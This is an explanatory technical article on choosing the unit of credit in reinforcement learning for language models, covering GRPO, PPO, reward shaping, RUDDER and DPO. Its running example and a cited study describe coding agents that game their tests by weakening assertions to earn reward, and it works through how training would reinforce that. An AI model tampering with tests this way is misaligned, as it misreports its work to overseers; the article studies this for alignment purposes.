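# Choosing the unit of credit in alignment training, from tokens to whole agent trajectories

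## What is a unit of credit?

A unit of credit is the stretch of model behaviour that receives one common training signal. It may be a single token (a word or a fragment of a word), a line of reasoning, a whole answer or everything a software agent did on a task. Reinforcement learning is now a standard late stage of language model training. During this stage, a grader scores the model's output, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of output that scored well more likely. The model writes one token at a time, but the grader usually scores something far longer, such as an essay, a proof or a repaired program, so the designer of the training has to decide which tokens each score applies to. Credit assignment is the broader problem of working out how much each part of the model's behaviour contributed to the result.

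The choice of unit matters for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, because training strengthens everything inside a well-scored unit, including behaviour nobody wanted. For example, a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, might be asked to fix a bug. It opens the faulty source file. It then edits one of the tests to check only that the function returns something, instead of checking for the correct value. It submits code that still contains the bug. The grader runs the tests, including the weakened one, and they all pass, so the run earns a reward of 1. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

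If the reward attaches to the whole run, training makes all three actions more likely, including both the sensible reading of the file and the sabotage of the test. If a judge scores each action separately, it can approve the reading and penalize the edit, provided it recognizes the edit as sabotage. If every token gets its own signal, the effect depends on where that signal comes from. Training on a monitor that flags the edit's tokens will make them less likely. A model that predicts the final reward will also single out those tokens, but training on its predictions will make them more likely, and by a larger amount than the rest, because weakening the test is what made a pass likely.

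Agents do this in practice. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, ran an automated review of its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at software tasks and found what it calls test-oracle tampering in 3.69% of them. The category covers weakened assertions, skipped tests and altered expected outputs. It is loosely defined, since the team's own example is an agent that added a new test file after noting an instruction to leave the tests alone. Attempts with tampering passed less often than attempts overall (47% against 60%). But the reward depended only on the final state of the code, so the tampering attempts that passed, under 2% of all attempts, received the same reward as an honest repair would have.

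### Tokens, steps, turns, responses and episodes

A step is a stretch of reasoning inside one answer, such as a line of a proof. A turn is one complete model output between two inputs from a user, a tool or an environment. In the example, the command that opens the file, the edit to the test and the submission are each one turn. A response is one whole answer to a prompt. An episode, which many papers call a trajectory, is a run of a task from first prompt to final result.

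When a model answers a mathematics question in one go, the turn, the response and the episode are the same text, which divides only into steps and tokens. With an agent, they are no longer the same. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes an episode as a list of turns, each turn as a list of segments and each segment as a list of tokens. Software fixes the boundaries of tokens and turns, but someone has to choose where steps and segments begin and end, for instance by splitting the text at every line break.

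The same term can mean different things in different papers. A segment in Zhang's scheme is part of a turn, but in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on its agent models, a segment is a whole turn. The Xiaomi scheme also counts system messages, user messages and tool results as segments, though only segments the model wrote contribute to the training loss. In the running example, the contents of the source file are part of the episode but receive no credit, because the model did not write them.

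An episode can also contain several threads of text, because agents can hand work to sub-agents or replace an overlong history with a summary. *QwenGyre* (2026), which describes a training framework for very long tasks, traces one run in which an agent built a Python software kit from a written specification. The run made 636 requests to the model and produced ten candidate training trajectories. Three came from the main agent, including one summary, and seven came from five calls to sub-agents. Joining the conversations end to end would be a mistake, because the model would train on tokens as if they had been generated with earlier messages in context that were not there. Rewarding the whole episode therefore requires deciding which of the ten trajectories share the reward.

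The sizes differ by orders of magnitude. According to Zhang, an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens of reasoning, while a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to more than 30,000. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on a 2025 contest. Agent episodes run from ten to over a hundred turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *MiMo-V2.6* reports between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens per episode in its training data.

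An episode's length depends on the model as well as the task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied the harness, the software that wraps a model and turns it into an agent. The median SWE-bench run took 39 to 42 turns with a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 model and 70 to 74 with a 550-billion-parameter one. Without the planning component, the smaller model's median fell to 5 turns and the larger model's rose to 108. Developers also cap episodes to save money. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) capped training runs at 60 turns or about 65,000 tokens, and evaluation runs at 150 turns or twice as many tokens. A 60-turn cap would cut off more than half of the larger Nemotron model's runs, so the longest stretch that can receive credit in training may be shorter than the behaviour that matters in use.

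### How a reward reaches a token

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Most of the algorithms applied to language models are policy gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces them to a product of two quantities: the direction in which to move the weights to make a token more likely, and a number for how good the token was. Over a whole episode the update is

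$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t\,g_t\Big],\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $g_t$ is the direction that makes the token at position $t$ more likely, $s_t$ is the text before that position, $a_t$ is the token the model chose there, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability it gave that token. The remaining symbol, $A_t$, is the advantage, meaning how much better the token did than expected. In words, training pushes the log-probability of each token up or down in proportion to its advantage. As *TPPO* (2026) puts the same point, the sign of the advantage sets the direction of the push and its absolute size sets the weight.

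The sum over tokens appears even when the reward belongs to the whole episode. The probability of an episode is a product with one factor for each token the model wrote and one for each reply from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out of the gradient, because the model's weights do not affect how a file system responds to a command. This leaves one term for each token the model wrote, so a single score for the episode must still be turned into a number for each of those tokens, even if only by copying it.

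The advantage compares the reward with an expected reward, called the baseline. With raw rewards of 0 and 1, successes would raise the probability of their tokens and failures would have no effect. Subtracting a baseline makes failures count too. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token reduces noise without changing the average update. The main algorithms differ largely in how they get the baseline.

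Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from other attempts at the same prompt. The model produces a group of $G$ responses, the grader gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, and each response receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ then gets that same number. Suppose the coding agent attempts its bug four times and only the run that weakened the test passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing run gets an advantage of +1.73 and each honest failure gets −0.58. If three of the four had passed, each pass would have got only +0.58. A hack therefore gets three times the advantage when it is the only success as when it is one of three, and it is most likely to be the only success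 on the hardest tasks. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. This is one reason to use large groups. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question, while Xiaomi sampled 16 and discarded groups in which every attempt had the same outcome.

Copying one number onto every token is less crude than it sounds, because behaviour that the whole group shares cancels out, leaving the difference between the run that passed and the runs that failed. Suppose all four runs begin with the same command to open the file. That command receives +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero, at least before any adjustment for length. The cancellation is exact only while the preceding text is identical. Agents' histories diverge after a turn or two and never match again, so the optimizer has to average over many tasks instead.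 Zhang calls the shared advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories, and notes that one wrong tool call on turn 3 gives dozens of correct later actions the same penalty. Responses in the original DeepSeekMath training were at most 1,024 tokens long. Xiaomi's training starts from the same shared advantage, with episodes more than a hundred times as long.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, learns its expectation instead. At every token, a second network, called the value function or critic, predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. This network is usually about as large as the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the critic from the reward model, which scores a complete response, while the critic predicts that score from a partial one. Newcomers often confuse the two. Usually, the last token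 receives the full score, and earlier tokens carry only a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. A formula called generalized advantage estimation then converts the score and the predictions into an advantage for each token.

That formula has a dial, $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=1$ a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's forecast at that token, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives. With $\lambda=0$ it is only the change in the forecast from one token to the next. Some invented numbers show the difference. Say the critic forecasts a reward of 0.3 at the start of the episode and still 0.3 after the agent has read the file. Once the agent has weakened the test the forecast rises to 0.9, and the submission then earns 1. Treating each turn as a single action and ignoring the drift penalty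 gives these advantages:

| Turn | GRPO, one pass in four | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file | +1.73 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Weakens the test | +1.73 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Submits the code | +1.73 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The last column has by far the best credit assignment, in that it singles out the turn that produced the reward, but this also concentrates the reinforcement on the hack. The critic is working correctly here, because it is meant to forecast the reward that the tests will give, and the edit did raise that reward. The middle column is less precise because it credits everything that came before the forecast went up.

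A developer may not be able to get the sharper column. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports that training with $\lambda=0$ needs far fewer samples, but only if the value function is accurate enough. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value function, or critic, partly to save memory and partly because it may be hard to train one that is accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the last.

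### Four choices that often go by one name

The labels "token-level" and "trajectory-level" can refer to what the judge looks at, how the algorithm divides credit, how it averages the losses of individual tokens, or how far back a later reward counts. A developer can set each of these separately, so one label doesn't fully describe a training method.

The evidence a judge uses may cover much less than the unit of credit. A test suite runs on the final state of the repository, but its result can determine the credit for every token that led there, which is how the weakened test goes undetected. The evidence can also cover more. For many of its coding tasks, Xiaomi uses a grader model that compares all the attempts at a task side by side, ranks the passing solutions and can run its own tests. If it confirms that an agent relied on a leaked answer, the reward for that episode drops to zero.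 The Qwen Team built a monitor that audits the full record of an episode, including commands, network accesses and edited files, but applies its penalty to tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, so its judgements also apply to whole answers.

Once a response has been judged, its credit has to be divided among its tokens. Plain GRPO gives every token the same advantage. DeepSeekMath tried both outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, and process rewards, which go to intermediate steps. With process rewards, a reward model scores each step of a solution, the algorithm normalizes those scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalized scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, their tokens get +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The first step's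 tokens get +0.5 instead of +1 because of the mistake in the second step, which the third step only partly offsets.

*MiMo-V2.6* assigns one advantage per episode and then adjusts it for particular turns, because outcome rewards can reinforce faulty intermediate behaviour. Automatic rules flag malformed markup and invalid tool calls. In an episode with a positive advantage, the flagged tokens have theirs set to zero, and the algorithm redistributes their share to the unflagged tokens. In an episode with a negative advantage, the flagged tokens take a larger penalty and the others a smaller one. A rule that flagged the sabotage in the running example would stop training from reinforcing it. The rules Xiaomi describes cover format and tool errors, though, and an edit that weakens a test need not contain either.

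Once every token has an advantage, the aggregation rule combines thousands of loss terms into one update. Averaging within each answer first gives a token in a short answer more influence than a token in a long one, while averaging over all tokens at once weights them equally. Neither rule changes what the judge evaluated or the advantage each token received.

How much credit a later reward gives to earlier steps depends first on what the designers treat as an action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional preference training as a decision problem with a single action, in which the model responds to a prompt and the whole response is the action, so there is no later reward to discount. It describes agent training as a sequence of actions in a world that the agent can only partly observe, with a discount factor $\gamma$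 below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Lambert reports that practically all training on human feedback sets $\gamma$ to 1, because the score applies to the complete answer and discounting would reduce the credit for early tokens for no good reason, but expects that discounting may become relevant again for agents.

The choice of unit greatly affects how much discounting shrinks credit. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves the first of 64 turns with about half of the final reward, while the same discount per token leaves less than a ten-thousandth of it after a thousand tokens. PPO's $\lambda$ has a similar effect even without discounting. At 0.95 per token, a change in the critic's forecast a hundred tokens after an action adds only about 0.6% of its size to that action's credit, so the forecast has to reflect the action's importance soon after it happens. A designer can also deliberately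 shorten the horizon, so that an action gets no credit for anything beyond that horizon.

Set side by side, common systems mix the answers freely.

| System | Judge examines | Tokens with a common advantage | Averaging of token losses | Reach of later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Whole response | None; the critic's forecasts separate them | Often within each response | Usually undiscounted |
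| GRPO, outcome rewards (*DeepSeekMath*) | Whole response | All in the response | Within each response | Final score reaches every token in full |
| GRPO, process rewards (*DeepSeekMath*) | Each step | All in the step | Within each response | Scores of the current and later steps |
| Xiaomi's agent training (*MiMo-V2.6*) | Test results, plus complete episodes for many coding tasks | All the model wrote in the episode, except flagged tokens | Within each prompt's group | Final reward reaches every turn in full |

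Even tokens with the same advantage do not all get the same update. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole trajectory but computes and clips the importance ratio for each token. This ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. It starts at 1 and drifts as the weights change, and clipping removes a token's contribution to the update once the ratio has gone too far. Xiaomi's initial limits are 0.2 and 5. Two tokens in the turn that weakens the test may therefore have the same advantage, while one gets a full update and the other gets none. Lambert describes a variant, group sequence policy optimization, that computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole response, on the reasoning that the correction should use the same unit as the reward.

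## When does dividing a reward keep the same goal?

A designer can spread the reward for a finished task over an episode in many ways. Some don't change which policy has the highest expected reward, so the finer signal affects only how fast the model learns. Others change the goal, so the model can get more reward by doing something other than the task.

### Credits that telescope

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are safe. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. A state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the text so far and the files on disk. When the model moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

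$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Any function can serve as the potential, but an estimate of the chance of success is a natural choice. Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the additions telescope: each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out.

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

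If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The model cannot change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument also works from the middle of an episode. Klassen (2016) shows in lecture slides on the proof that the value of every action available in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between actions don't change. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

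Suppose an agent's estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after its first turn and 0.2 after its second, and the third turn then completes the task. Without discounting, the credits are:

| Turn | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 (episode over) | 1 | +0.8 |

The credits add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the opening estimate. If the third turn had failed, its credit would have been −0.2 and the total −0.5. The total for success is still exactly 1 higher than the total for failure, regardless of the estimates in between.

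Designers can easily forget to set the estimate to zero when the episode ends. If the designer rewards each change in the estimate but never subtracts the last estimate, a failed episode that starts with an estimate of 0.5 and ends in a promising-looking state with an estimate of 0.9 earns +0.4, when it should earn −0.5.

A bonus of 0.1 for each plausible step has no matching deduction. If a correct answer earns 1, reaching it in three steps earns 1.3, while a wrong answer padded to fourteen plausible steps earns 1.4. Klassen gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 for every move and receives 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, the cyclist gains 1 from every round trip, so it can keep collecting reward by going forward and back forever. Deducting 3 for each move away turns that gain into a loss of 2. The problem first appeared in practice in 1998, when Randløv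 and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal and it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, only rescaling the whole reward or adding a difference of potentials is guaranteed to keep the best policy the same. The process rewards in *DeepSeekMath* are not differences of potentials, so the guarantee does not cover them.

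Paying for the level of an estimate instead of its change is a more tempting mistake. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare the two. Take any reference policy $\mu$, and reward each action with its advantage under $\mu$, meaning how much the action changes the expected result if $\mu$ takes over afterwards. The total that another policy $\pi$ can expect is then

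$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\right]=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

where $J$ is the expected original reward. Since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, the best policy is unchanged, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy. Now suppose the designer rewards each action with the expected result after it, and doesn't subtract the expected result before it. Jia and colleagues construct a task, with total rewards between 0 and 1, in which the policy that maximizes these scores falls short of the best one by at least a third. They note that this way of scoring steps is common in language model training.

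Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* offers another explanation of why shaping keeps the same goal. For several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with different initial guesses about the value of each action. The choice of potential can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good those guesses are.

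The guarantee applies to the reward as the designer wrote it, including any loopholes. If weakening a test is the most reliable way to pass it, the best policy under that reward weakens the test with or without shaping.

### Return decomposition

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea by training a network on completed episodes to predict the total reward, or return, from the part of the episode it has read so far. Each step's credit is the change in the prediction, and these credits replace the delayed reward. At the end of the episode, a correction adds the difference between the actual return and the sum of the credits. If the network's last prediction is 0.9 and the task succeeds with a return of 1, the correction is 0.1. Every episode therefore keeps its original total, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictor is poor.

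A good predictor speeds up learning because the credit arrives with the action. With a perfect predictor, the expected future credit is always zero, so the learner can value an action by averaging the credits that action receives. Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning on 32 of 52 Atari games and slowed it on 20. It raised final scores on 29 games and lowered them on 23. The overall gain was modest and was clearest on games with long delays, such as Bowling.

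The predictor can credit the wrong steps even when the totals stay correct. Its forecast may change when the true chance of success hasn't, which creates what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call spurious rewards. Or its forecast may not change until a later state reveals the result. For example, a coding agent might write the correct fix on turn 3 and run the tests on turn 9. If the predictor learns to rely on the test output, turn 9 gets the credit that turn 3 earned. RUDDER counters this by feeding the network the differences between consecutive states, so that no single input contains the whole history.

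### Less noise, at the risk of bias

Finer credit usually helps by reducing noise in the updates. Suppose the first turn in the worked example raises the true chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Crediting it with the final reward minus the opening estimate gives +0.5 in 80% of episodes and −0.5 in the rest. The average is +0.3, which is correct, but the standard deviation is 0.4 because the credit includes the luck of every later turn. Crediting it with the change in an accurate forecast gives +0.3 every time.

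With a single reward at the end, the basic update is the same whether an answer is treated as one action or as thousands, so calling each token a separate action does not reduce the noise. Jang (2026) makes this point in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, correcting an earlier claim of his own. The noise falls only if there are real intermediate rewards, because each action's credit can then leave out the rewards that came before it. How fast the noise grows with length is less clear. Zhang says the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns, while Jang points out that the contributions of different tokens can be correlated, in which case the variance may grow with the square of the length.

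The λ formula from the previous section controls how much a developer relies on the critic's forecasts. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) interprets it as shaping, with the critic's forecast as the potential and λ as an extra discount on later credits. With λ = 1, there is no extra discount, so the later forecasts cancel and a wrong critic adds noise but no bias. With λ below 1, the forecasts no longer cancel fully, so the critic's errors introduce bias.

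Suppose the first turn is useless, so the chance of success stays at 0.5, but the critic forecasts 0.9. With λ = 0, the first turn receives +0.4 every time, and the next turn receives 0.4 less than it should, whatever action it contains. The episode's total credit is still right, but training reinforces a useless action and penalizes the one after it. With λ = 0.95, the forecast error adds only 0.02 to the first turn's credit, because the error is multiplied by 1 − λ. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as a worse problem than noise, because more data reduces noise, whereas biased updates can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data.

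The shaping theorem's guarantee is limited in practice because it applies only to a learner that counts all later credits in full. Judging each turn only by its own credit reduces noise the most, but it also makes the goal depend on the predictor's accuracy.

### How much data do outcome rewards need?

Jia and colleagues also asked how much a learner loses if it sees only totals. They start from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with its total reward and no step rewards. The learner fits a reward for every step so that the fitted rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then trains on the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

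$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of episodes and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, one of which has to be the true one. The coverage assumption is in $C$. It compares how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state with how often the policy that produced the data did so, and $C$ is the largest such ratio. If $\pi$ does things that the recorded episodes never contain, $C$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

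The result is surprising because a fitted model might overrate one step by 0.5, underrate the next by 0.5 and still match every total. The proof relies on states that many episodes reach and leave by different routes. If the errors before such a state added up differently from route to route, the totals would be off for some combinations of routes in and out, and the fit would be poor.

Earlier analyses typically required coverage of whole episodes, a much stronger condition. For example, in a task with 20 choices between two options, the recorded policy might choose at random while the new policy always takes the first option. If the states keep no record of earlier choices, each state-action pair is at most twice as common under the new policy, so $C$ is 2, but the complete sequence of choices is about a million times as common.

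For a language model this saving mostly disappears. Its state contains all the text so far, so two different routes never lead to the same state. In their analysis of DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that with tokens as actions, their coverage condition essentially becomes the older one about whole trajectories. The factor for length is also large. If the error grows with $H^{3/2}$, the data requirement grows with $H^3$, a factor of about 262,000 for a 64-turn episode. This is an upper limit, and the real requirement may be far lower, but a problem that is "no harder up to polynomial factors" can still be much harder in practice.

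The guarantee also assumes that the data was collected in advance, whereas reinforcement learning usually collects new episodes as the policy changes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if the environment allows good coverage. They also describe a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With step rewards, known algorithms need about $d^2$ samples for a given accuracy.

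Both papers define step rewards as parts that add up to the outcome. A person who marks a line of a proof as wrong, or a monitor that flags a weakened test, adds information that the outcome does not contain. The theorems therefore don't show whether such judgements are worth collecting.

### The process reward inside GRPO

When every attempt in a GRPO group opens with the same command, the advantages on that command cancel. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, generalize this to openings that only some of the attempts share. They prove that GRPO with outcome rewards makes the same update as a method that scores each shared opening separately, using the average final reward of the attempts that begin with it. This works because identical tokens after identical text have identical gradients, so their advantages add up to the average advantage times the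 number of attempts that share the opening. The proof assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group at once and that the optimizer makes one update per batch, which keeps the importance ratio at 1.

In one example, three of six responses begin with the tokens J, K and L. Those three earn 1, 0 and 0, and the others earn 0.5 each. The responses that begin with JKL average 0.33, and the whole group averages 0.42. Dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation gives the opening an advantage of −0.22. Training therefore makes the opening less likely, even though the best response begins with it.

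Sullivan and Koller consider this a flaw, made worse because the push counts three times, once for each response. Their variant, λ-GRPO (its λ is unrelated to PPO's), divides the push by the number of responses that share the token. It beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across five mathematics benchmarks and two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. But the negative advantage is arguably correct. Two of the three continuations failed, so the opening has a below-average chance of success under the current policy, and GRPO strongly reinforces the token that led from it to success. Counting a token each time it occurs also makes the update an estimate of the gradient of expected reward. λ-GRPO's update is no longer such an estimate, so it may change what the policy learns as well as how fast it learns.

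Shared openings are common in short mathematical answers. When Sullivan and Koller trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained one. But a single shared first token counts as a shared opening, so the figure does not measure how much of an answer gets finer credit. Once agents' histories have diverged, every token receives the plain outcome advantage. The equivalence also adds no information to the update, because the implied step scores are averages of the same final rewards. If only one run passes, and it is the only one that weakened a test, the step scores favour the sabotage as strongly as the outcome reward does.

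Sullivan and Koller rewrite an existing update, and Jia and colleagues bound the amount of data needed by an idealized learner with unlimited computing power. Neither result shows that outcome rewards work as well as step rewards in practice.

### What an action caused

The credits so far have been predictions or averages. Whether a particular action caused the result is a harder question, and Zhang's survey contains two results on when data can answer it. Zhang defines an action's effect by comparison with an alternative:

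$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[R^{a}-R^{a'}\mid z\right]$$

Here $R^{a}$ is the reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $z$, and $R^{a'}$ is the reward if it takes the alternative $a'$. The state $z$ includes anything hidden that affects the result. The quantity also depends on which alternative is chosen, who acts afterwards and for how long, and how the grader scores the result.

According to the first result, restoring the state is enough to estimate the effect of taking $a$ instead of $a'$. Each pair of runs starts with the environment exactly as it was before the action, takes $a$ in one run and $a'$ in the other, and keeps everything downstream the same. The average difference in reward over repeated pairs is an unbiased estimate of the effect. For the coding agent, this would mean restoring a snapshot of the repository and continuing with and without the edit to the test.

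The second result is that text logs alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's counterexample uses a hidden fair coin. The text before the action is always the same, the action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. To make this concrete, imagine a log that keeps an agent's text but omits the screenshots it saw. Each screenshot shows a warning light, which is on half of the time. The agent clears a cache when the light is on and leaves the cache alone when it is off, and the task always succeeds. Two different worlds fit this log perfectly:

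| | Light on, clears | Light on, leaves | Light off, clears | Light off, leaves | Average effect of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 (in the log) | 0 | 1 | 1 (in the log) | +½ |
| World B | 1 (in the log) | 1 | 0 | 1 (in the log) | −½ |

In world A, clearing the cache always works, and leaving it works only half of the time. In world B it is the other way round. The two combinations that would tell the worlds apart never occur, so neither a longer log nor a smarter judge would help. One restored run with the light off and the cache cleared would settle it by showing whether the task fails.

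Ordinary policy gradient training avoids this problem as long as the training record contains everything the model saw. The model samples its action at random given that input, so its choice cannot depend on anything missing from the record. The risk is greater for judges that score actions from stored or shortened logs. Zhang treats scores from critics, process reward models and language model judges as predictions unless someone has checked them against actual reruns or continuations.

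Rerunning a model by feeding it the old text does not restore its exact internal state, and even resuming the model exactly does not restore the files, web pages or databases it was working with. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ by chance, since an effect smaller than that difference could be noise.

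## How does preference training spread one judgement over an answer?

No test suite can check whether an answer is helpful or suitably polite, so preference training takes its reward from people's choices. A person reads two complete responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two summaries of a Reddit post about a job interview. One correctly reports an offer of 38k for an entry-level position, and the other is identical except that it reports 250k for a management position. Someone who prefers the first summary records only that choice, without marking the salary or the job title.

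The usual way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance of choosing $y_w$.

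### A score on the last token

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the classical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, then fit a reward model to human comparisons, and finally train the language model against the reward model with PPO. PPO adds the reward model's score at the last token and charges a penalty for drift at every token:

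$$r_t=-\beta\,\ell_t+\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \ell_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before token $y_t$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, whose style the developer wants to stay close to. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the reference gave it 0.25, then with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for that token is about 0.07. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the total penalty per response equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference.

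Every token therefore has its own reward, but the part that varies from token to token does not depend on the reader's judgement. A wrong salary incurs no token-level penalty if both models assign it the same probability. Any finer division of credit for the judgement has to come from PPO's critic.

### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains on the comparisons directly. The method starts from a known formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty:

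$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry compares two responses to that prompt. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

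$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ell_t$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $\ell_t$ is the same log-ratio as in the KL penalty. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, on each token. This weight falls from near $\beta$ when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin to near zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

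In DPO, the pushes on identical tokens cancel when the text before them is also identical, as with the shared openings in GRPO. If the two job summaries were a training pair, everything before the salary would cancel, and DPO would push the figures 38k and 250k in opposite directions at full strength. The words after the salary follow different text, so their pushes would cancel only partly. DPO would locate this error fairly well because the summaries differ in little else. But two responses that a model writes independently usually diverge within a few words, and from then on DPO pushes up everything in the preferred response, including its mistakes.

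### Does DPO learn a value for each token?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO nevertheless learns a token-level value function. With $a_t$ for the next token, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total future reward, net of the KL penalty, that the best policy can expect after choosing that token, and $V^*(s_t)$ is the corresponding value before the choice. For this kind of penalized problem, the best policy satisfies

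$$\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$$

A language model turns its raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a formula of the same form. Any language model is therefore the best policy for some token-level reward, and its raw scores, scaled by $\beta$, serve as $Q^*$. Expanding $Q^*$ into the immediate reward, the reference term and the value of the next state gives

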